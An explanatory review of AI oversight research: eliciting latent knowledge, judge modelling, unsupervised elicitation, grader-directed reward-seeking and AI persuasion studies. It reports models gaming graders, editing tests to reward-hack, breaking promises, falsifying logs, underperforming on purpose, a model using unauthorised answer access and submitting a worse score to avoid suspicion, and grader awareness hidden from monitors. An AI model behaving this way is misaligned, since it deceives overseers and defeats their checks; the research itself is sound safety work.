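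When Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model to act as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its best level as training continued, which is more useful because, outside mathematics, a developer often has no correct answers to check against and wouldn't know when to stop training.

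The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. A 150-word limit prevented this, but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors, even when a longer explanation might have helped the judge.

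## What if a model reports what the judge would believe instead of what is true?

A debater that predicts Ruth well could win by telling her something false that she would believe, even when its calculations contain the true answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train a model to give the true answer instead.

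### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system runs the machinery of an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, and a model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each one. The system then carries out the sequence whose forecast video Ruth would rate highest.

Ruth can't follow most of the action sequences, so she judges them by the video. One sequence might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos would show a diamond on its pedestal, so Ruth would rate the sequences equally. The search could easily pick the second one, although nobody designed the system to deceive her.

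Adding cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on that. A more capable system might find a way around each new camera, and the owners would be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

If the predictor forecasts the second video correctly, its calculations must contain information about the tampering, because without it the predictor would forecast an empty pedestal. So developers could add a component called the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases in which Ruth can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases she can't follow.

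Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what Ruth would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | Ruth's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
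| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a fake, and Ruth is fooled | Yes | No (marked wrong) | Yes (marked right) |
| After training, the system tampers with the camera | None | No | Yes |

In the first two cases, Ruth is right and both reporters match her label, so training favours neither. In the third, her label is wrong, and training penalises the reporter that gave the true answer. The developers built the reporter for the last case, where the human simulator is useless. A reporter can become a human simulator without reasoning about its grader, because training favours whatever calculation best matches the labels.

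### When better prediction of the judge makes this worse

How much a human simulator gains from Ruth's mistakes depends on how well it predicts her. Suppose she labels 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. The direct translator matches 980 of her labels, and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. But a simulator that predicts only 950 of her labels does worse than the translator.

A reporter can combine the two approaches by giving the true answer by default and switching to Ruth's answer only where it predicts she will be wrong. If it correctly predicts 10 of her 20 mistakes and wrongly predicts a mistake in 2 other cases, it matches 988 labels, 8 more than the translator. A model therefore only needs to predict some of Ruth's mistakes to gain from this, even if it isn't good at predicting her overall. The more of her mistakes it can predict, the more false answers training will reward.

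It may not need much information about Ruth either, since a good fake diamond would fool almost anyone. If several people label each case, taking the majority answer will remove most mistakes that only Ruth makes, but not the mistakes that people share. Training on Ruth's labels alone also rewards the model for learning the mistakes that only she makes.

Better prediction can also make simulation easier to learn. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs some model of how people think, and the reporter could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the two together. But they don't think preventing reuse would solve the problem, because the reporter could learn to simulate people from scratch. If the predictor is complicated enough, learning to do this may still be simpler than learning to translate the predictor's calculations.

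A model that can predict both the truth and Ruth's judgment can also help remove errors from her labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, which should be relatively easy for such a model. Developers could also penalise only answers she is confident are wrong, and recheck the few labels that push the reporter hardest towards simulating her judgment.

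They consider label errors the more manageable part of the problem. Even if Ruth never made a mistake, the two reporters would get the same score in training, and the result would depend on which one training finds more easily.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by having one person propose a training method and another look for any plausible situation in which it would produce a human simulator. They reject the method if they find even one such situation. This standard is very demanding, so a method that fails it might still work on the models developers actually build.

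One idea is to penalise reporters that use a lot of computation. A human simulator has to reproduce Ruth's reasoning to answer even a simple question, whereas a translator might only have to look up the answer. But as the predictor grows, translating can take more and more computation, while simulating Ruth takes about the same amount. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, for instance, a translator may have to combine information about a huge number of them to tell whether there is a diamond in the room. The penalty would then favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than most of their others, because developers might be able to choose training questions hard enough to give the translator an advantage.

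In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The center's *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and gives a counterexample to each.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters for varied answers. If one video shows the real diamond and an identical video comes from a hacked camera, a human simulator gives the same answer for both. A direct translator answers yes for the first and no for the second, so its answers vary more. But a reporter can also vary its answers by randomising them. Suppose Ruth, after watching the video, would think there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe. The reporter can use the predictor's calculations as a source of random numbers and answer yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time. Its answers would then vary without depending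 on where the diamond is.

A more sophisticated version rewards the reporter only if its answers help another AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be much less helpful. But the reporter and the other AI could share a code that hides information in the choice of words. Developers can prevent this by allowing only short answers and checking that they are consistent with one another. Even then, the reporter could encode information in its answers to questions Ruth can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only by this more elaborate kind of code.

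Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. This could expose human simulators, because small changes in the world can cause sudden changes in what people believe. For example, a thief might carry out ten thefts, putting a screen in front of the camera faster each time. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator would report that the diamond is gone in all ten thefts, but a human simulator would report that it is safe in the tenth.

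This fails if a small change in how the predictor stores information can greatly change what that information means. For example, if the predictor keeps a list of sentences about the world, inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but may change whether it describes the diamond as safe or stolen. A truthful reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, and the penalty would count against it.

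The problem may still be solvable. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method works even in the worst case. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

### Using the judge's beliefs to interpret their feedback

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) accept that the judge will sometimes be wrong and use a model of the judge's beliefs to interpret the judge's feedback.

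One example comes from a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and people approved. Ordinary training treats this as approval of putting the hand in front of the ball. If the developers knew people thought the hand was holding the ball, they could treat it as approval of grasping instead.

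Lang and Forré assume that a judge cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour, and that each feature i has a value Rᵢ to the judge, which may be negative. For a behaviour x, λᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is really present. When the judge sees an observation o, εᵢ(o) is how strongly the judge believes it is present. Then

true value of x = Σ λᵢ(x) × Rᵢ

judge's score for o = Σ εᵢ(o) × Rᵢ.

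The developers know the scores and, in the basic version of the theory, λ and ε. They solve the second equation for the values R, then put those into the first to calculate what the judge would think of any behaviour if the judge understood it correctly.

In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Ruth scores two computer programs. Both work, and both have a security flaw, but she notices the flaw only in program B. She gives A a score of 2 and B a score of −3. Let w be the value she places on a working program and f the value she places on a flaw. She thought A had no flaw, so w = 2. She noticed B's flaw, so w + f = −3, which means f = −5. The true value of A to Ruth is therefore 2 − 5 = −3, although she gave it a 2.

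If Ruth had scored only A, f could have been any number, and the developers might have ended up rewarding flaws. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears exactly when any two sets of values that the developers consider possible, and that would produce the same scores, also agree about every behaviour the AI could produce. This is guaranteed if, for every behaviour x, the list of true feature strengths λ(x) is a weighted sum of the lists ε(o) that describe what the judge believed (the weights can be negative). In practice, Ruth can miss a type of flaw most of the time, as long as she sometimes notices it.

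If the developers are wrong about what Ruth believed, they can infer the wrong values without noticing. Suppose they mix up the two programs and think she noticed the flaw in A but missed the one in B. They will conclude that w = −3 and f = 5, which fits both scores perfectly. Training would then reward security flaws and penalise working programs.

A more likely error is to assume that Ruth noticed both flaws. Digital twins tend to show more knowledge than the people they represent, and a model of Ruth's beliefs could easily have the same fault. The developers would then have two contradictory scores for what looks like the same kind of program. The best compromise is the average, −0.5, which is much too high for a flawed program that deserves −3.

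The developers don't need an exact model of Ruth's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a different model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the correct one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a capable AI model's internal representations. The ordinary model would supply λ. For ε, developers could prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tune it to do so, or use an earlier and less capable version of it, which might miss the same things people do.

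In effect, this uses a human simulator to interpret feedback and keeps it separate from the model that infers what really happened. This use of judge prediction is promising but so far only theoretical. Lang and Forré call the construction of ε their most precarious assumption, because a model prompted to imitate a person may change its answers without changing its internal representations to match. They also haven't shown that a nearly correct belief model gives nearly correct values. A simulation of a typical evaluator would also miss mistakes specific to Ruth.

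### Experiments with unreliable labels

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) trained language models on unreliable example answers, including some that people had written under time pressure. The models copied the errors and performed well below what they could do after training on correct answers. The usual next step, training on people's comparisons between answers, added little or nothing when the comparisons were unreliable too. Using the comparisons to correct the example answers and then training on the corrected set worked better, so at least some of the lost ability could be recovered even with unreliable feedback.

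Another option is to do without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of examples itself, by searching for the labels with the highest score on

α × predictability − number of contradictions.

Predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight in the score. Labels that mark correct mathematical solutions as true and incorrect ones as false follow a pattern the model can recognise, so they score higher than arbitrary labels. The second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the score.

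Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels, both on mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. The result on misconceptions is encouraging because labels that followed popular belief would often have been wrong. However, those questions had been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers before. The method also beat training on human labels at judging which of two chatbot replies was better. But Wen and colleagues defined the right answer on that test as the majority vote of four people, so the result shows that the method matched a consensus better than single raters' labels did.

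Their clearest evidence that a model can outdo the people who label its data comes from a task in which the model had to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Five people who tried this were right only 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse when its prompt contained examples the five people had labelled.

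The method can't replace a judge whose tastes define the right answer. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing, because the poems contained no information about this person's taste, just as the two necklace answers don't show that Ruth likes long ones.

The pattern a model finds may also not be the truth, since "what most people would believe" could be just as consistent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related worry in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and stated in the prompt that a certain character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. They then tried several methods for getting the model to identify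 the right solution. Some used no labels, and others trained on much easier questions, as in the plan for the vault's reporter.

For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 points when the prompt included the character's opinion. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly all the methods sorted a set of political claims by political leaning more than by truth, even though the prompt asked whether the claims were true. Combining many predictors, or mixing label-free training with easy questions, only partly solved these problems.

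These results are a reason to worry about human simulators, but they don't directly demonstrate one. The character's opinion was written in the prompt, so the model didn't have to predict what anyone believed, and Canavan and colleagues didn't train on labels with human errors. They also used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

Training on easy questions did succeed in one case. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the larger model's internal calculations, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. The classifier then ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. With the smaller model, the figure was 67%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers could measure the difference because they knew which commands were malicious, but a developer who needs such a method because no person can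 tell which commands are malicious may not find out that it has failed.

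## Do models shape their work to the grader they expect?

Training can turn a model into a human simulator. A model that can predict verdicts could also use that ability while it works, by writing several drafts and submitting the one it predicts the judge will score highest. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some models adjust their work to the grader they expect, although the grader in these experiments is nearly always a program or another model.

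### What choosing the best draft gains

Suppose that predicted and real scores both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from the average draft. If their correlation is r, a draft with a prediction p above average will get a real score that is r × p above average, give or take some luck. The highest of 16 predictions is typically 1.77 standard deviations above average, so

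average gain from 16 drafts = 1.77r.

A weak predictor with r = 0.3 gains 0.53 standard deviations, and a good one with r = 0.8 gains 1.41. If Ruth compared the chosen draft with another picked at random, she would prefer the chosen one about 65% of the time with the weak predictor and 87% with the good one. Writing more drafts helps less than predicting better. At r = 0.3, going from 16 drafts to 64 gains about as much as raising r to 0.4.

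The relevant r here is the correlation across drafts of the same answer. A predictor may do well on a mixed set of answers because some are obviously bad, yet rank 16 similar drafts by one model poorly.

Whether a higher score means better work depends on what the predictor has learned. Suppose Ruth's score has two unrelated parts, the quality of the draft and her own errors, such as missing mistakes in long answers:

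score = 0.8 × quality + 0.6 × error.

The table shows the average gain from choosing the best of 16 drafts, again in standard deviations.

| What the predictor has learned | r | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Ruth's errors only | 0.6 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Both, perfectly | 1 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 1.06 |

A model with the first predictor simply submits better work. With the second, it exploits Ruth's errors and the work doesn't improve at all. The third predicts Ruth best and wins the highest score, but the work is worse than with the first. (For the necklace question, where taste decides what is right, Ruth's liking for long answers would count as quality.)

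Training can make a model's work suit a grader even if the model doesn't predict what the grader will favor. For example, a model may write long answers only because training rewarded them. To find out whether a model is responding to the grader it expects, researchers have to change what it knows or believes about the grader and check whether its work changes.

### Telling a model who will judge

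Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, did this by naming the judge. They took 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, and had a model answer each one twice. One prompt named the LLM judge that would evaluate the answer, and the other called the judge "Anonymous". The judge then chose between the two answers. For each pairing of a model and a judge, the result is

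win-lose ratio = wins for the named-judge answer / (100 − wins for the named-judge answer).

Sixty wins would give a ratio of 1.5. The formula counts ties as losses, so the ratios may understate the benefit of knowing the judge.

Most ratios were above 1. Models adapted best to Llama as a judge and worst to DeepSeek, which Choi and colleagues think may be due to the models' release dates. DeepSeek did worse when it knew it would be judging itself, with a ratio of 0.63, or about 39 wins in 100 questions. With so few questions, a ratio between 0.67 and 1.5 could easily be chance, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single ratio.

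In one example, a Claude model described the growing conditions for wild sugarcane. When it knew that OpenAI's o4-mini would judge its answer, it added sections on sunlight and spacing, and o4-mini preferred that answer for being more complete. Most readers might have preferred it too. In another example, Llama chose a different interesting fact, which could just be normal variation between two attempts.

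The experiment also lacks a control like the swapped examples in the PersonaJudge study. If models did equally well when the prompt named the wrong judge, the benefit would come from expecting to be evaluated rather than from knowing who the evaluator is.

The models were much worse at identifying another model without being told which it was. Choi and colleagues showed them a text and asked which of five model families had written it. The models were right 34% of the time if the model that wrote the text was old enough to have appeared in their training data, and 15% of the time if it was newer. A judge usually writes nothing before giving its verdict, so a model in training would have even less evidence to work from. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better.

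Knowing the audience can also be useful. When one model explained mathematics problems to another, telling the explainer the solver's identity raised the accuracy of some weaker solvers by up to 10%.

### Reasoning about graders that nobody mentioned

Models sometimes think about a grader without being prompted to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) calls this metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. For instance, a model fixing code may wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or doesn't know whether it is being trained or used.

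OpenAI tracked metagaming through part of the capability training of o3, one of its reasoning models, before safety training began. Metagaming became more common in the model's written reasoning, both in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. Remarks that a task looked like an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed to exist. In one test, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

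Thinking more about graders didn't consistently make the model behave worse. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its earlier survey answers, misbehaviour rose and fell during training with no clear overall change.

Later training, including safety training, had very different effects across tests. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the drop in metagaming on this last test means the model stopped thinking about the grader or stopped writing about it.

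Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures could be too low, because they cover only written reasoning that an automated check flagged and a person confirmed. But they are thousands of times lower than the rates in the alignment tests, which put the model in situations where the grader's preferences matter a great deal. OpenAI says metagaming does no harm in itself, but is concerned because a model has to reason this way before it can deliberately get around a monitor.

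### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might think about its grader and still do what the user wants. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a way to measure whether a model's beliefs about its grader change its behaviour (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

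The obvious test is to mention in the prompt a grader that rewards something other than what the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example. When a user asked a version of o3 from late in its training for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

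Prompts like this are unreliable because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference, which looked like loyalty to users, but the reason it gave was that it expected graders to reward that choice.

So Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, that treated an invented claim as fact. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's code grader rewards single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each side preferred, never how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

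grader gap = share of single quotes in the first copy − share in the second.

The gap is 100 points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the leadership, and zero for one that ignores both.

The opposing side is necessary because models infer one authority's views from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must agree with the law.

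To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that this model had learned its role least well and that the original model already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it means a change in the gap is better evidence than its absolute size.

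They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capability training, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training for all three comparisons: users, the leadership and an invented EU law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

Coding style is harmless, so another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

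| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version adapted to the grader in both directions. It also had the lowest rate of broken promises in the table, so a reward-seeking model that expects its grader to reward honesty can look more honest than a model less influenced by the grader. A second test, about falsifying reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

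Before it learned from any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the left column. Most of the 78-point difference therefore comes from the copy that learned that honesty is rewarded. The early version became more honest with either set of documents, perhaps because both sets mention honesty so often.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. These models had learned to reward-hack, or cheat to get a high score, by editing the tests meant to check their code. On one coding-style choice, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so at least the first model seems to have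 learned a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as the specific habit of editing tests.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on invented documents may also change a model in other ways, and a small gap might only mean that the model didn't recall the documents while working. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves.

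### Reasoning that models don't write down

Højmark and colleagues also ran tests designed to bring out reward-seeking without changing any beliefs. Two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without explicitly reasoning about graders.

Anthropic has looked for this kind of unstated reasoning in its models' internal calculations and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal calculations detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

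Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized" in the more capable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reports that awareness of the grader increased during training and was lower in deployment. According to a summary of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding tasks with a high risk of cheating showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was actively looking for something to exploit. In real use, the share with hidden awareness was about 3%.

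According to Digital Applied, this awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as how much it hedged or stressed that it had followed instructions, but not the code itself. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training. If both accounts are right, some of the reward was probably for presentation. That would resemble the second row of the table of drafts, where the score rises without an improvement in quality.

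Expecting a checker can also lead a model to aim for a lower score. In one incident, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Højmark and colleagues point out that awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than the grader gap. A monitor can detect that a model is representing its grader without showing that the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else.

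### Ordinary care, habit or reward-seeking

Much of what OpenAI counts as metagaming could be ordinary care about requirements. A programmer who asks which tests the code must pass is also thinking about the grader, and may write better code as a result. When instructions are vague, guessing what the grader will check may be the best way to guess what the user wants. But such care doesn't easily explain why a model would return 4 to someone who asked for an odd number, or break a promise that it believed the leadership wanted it to keep.

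Some grader-pleasing behaviour may be simple habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests. It could do this without representing a grader, and new information about the grader wouldn't change its behaviour. Unlike most other evidence, the grader gap can distinguish such habits from reward-seeking.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small model to follow a set of rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, and then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, even when they continued to reward it for following the rules. It still cheated less than an ordinary model on simple writing tasks that were unlike its training tasks. The experiment shows that a rule against gaming evaluations may not survive training that rewards gaming, but not whether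 the model was predicting what its grader would reward or had learned a set of tricks.

The larger gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments tested whether a model can exploit the weaknesses of a particular human judge. A program that checks code gives the same verdict every time, and a model can sometimes find and read its file. Individual LLM judges have their own weaknesses, which a model might exploit if it knew which one was grading. To exploit Ruth's, a model would have to know that she was the judge, have some record of her verdicts and predict her errors from it. PersonaJudge's results suggest that predicting a person's errors is still difficult, but as the arithmetic of drafts shows, even a weak prediction would give the model some advantage.

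Choi and colleagues recommend keeping identities hidden in evaluations. Suppose half of the variation in Ruth's errors is hers alone and other raters share the rest. A model that predicts her perfectly gains 1.77 in score and 1.41 in quality. A model that doesn't know who will judge can select only for quality and the shared errors. Even if it predicts those perfectly, its gain in score falls to 1.60, but its gain in quality rises to 1.56.

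## Does knowing the person make a model better at persuading or manipulating them?

A model that knows who its judge is could also try to change the judge's mind. Three abilities would help: predicting what the judge believes now, predicting which message would change that belief, and using arguments that persuade almost anyone. Only the first two require knowledge of the judge, and studies don't always separate the three.

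Suppose Ruth opposes a new tram line. A model that predicts this correctly may not be able to predict whether cost figures or a story about a commuter would persuade her more. The better message is also harder for a model to learn to predict. Researchers can check a prediction of Ruth's view by asking her, but they can't find out which of two messages would have moved her more, because reading the first changes how she reads the second. They have to compare groups of people who read different messages, and group averages reveal little about one person.

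*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Knowing the person could help a model do either.

### How persuasive are models in general?

In text conversations, leading models now out-persuade expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 6,923 people chat with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved those ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

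| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

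The models' advantage on policy questions seems to come mostly from the volume of information they supply. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to human length and speed, which also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Once Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims.

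A model may therefore be able to persuade a judge it knows nothing about. If it defends a wrong answer with 37 claims, Ruth won't have time to check them all. A trained evaluator might be harder to persuade than a survey participant, but the study didn't test that.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

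Persuasion may also be much weaker in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, and the third used only the ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes/no policy question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. (The 21 points can't be compared with the 13 points above, which are an average movement along a 100-point scale.)

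The covert chatbot used the first of the three abilities, arguing against whatever each person already believed, but it still had very little effect. This is most likely because it had to wait for the topic to come up, whereas the open conversation was entirely about that topic. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models instructed to argue for one side changed people's answers, while models giving ordinary informational answers had no measurable effect. Secrecy itself may matter less. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

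Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. These arguments are less reassuring about AI oversight, because Ruth can't ignore the model's argument the way a voter can ignore a chatbot's views on taxes. Her job is to read it, so her situation is more like the open conversation.

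### What does personal information add?

To answer this question, an experiment has to vary what the model knows about a person while keeping everything else the same. Few experiments do this, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies use the same message for everyone.

The largest such test is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the models in three ways. The simplest was to put the person's initial rating, and their explanation of it, in the prompt. The second was to fine-tune a model on past conversations together with that information and nine further facts, such as age and party. The third was to generate at least 12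 replies at each turn and send the one that a reward model, trained on past conversations, predicted would change the person's mind most.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive. For open models, using a reward model without personal profiles to choose replies that tend to persuade added 2.32 points, more than tailoring replies to the individual did.

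Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) appear to have found a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 people briefly debated GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them.

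That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than the human, so adding the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812/1.219). The original paper called this increase significant, but a calculation error had affected the test. The *Author Correction* that Salvi and colleagues published in September 2026 gives a confidence interval of −2.9% to +127.6% and reports that the increase is not significant (P = 0.07). A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still attributed the whole 81.2% to personalisation.

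If 30% of people would agree with GPT-4's side after a debate without personalisation, the estimate with the personal facts is 39%, and the interval runs from 29% to 49%. The result is therefore compatible with a large effect, the tiny one in the bigger study, or no effect.

Tailoring may also have mattered more in this experiment because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It couldn't persuade people by listing many facts, so its choice of argument may have counted for more.

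Results from donation experiments are mixed too. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short charity appeals written by humans or GPT-4.5 and let them give away a 10-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a person with the opposite traits. In the first experiment, the matched appeals raised no more than the generic ones, and the mismatched ones raised less. In the second, people gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus after reading matched appeals, compared with 11.1% for generic and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Both experiments used the same AI-written appeals, so better AI writing can't explain why the results differ.

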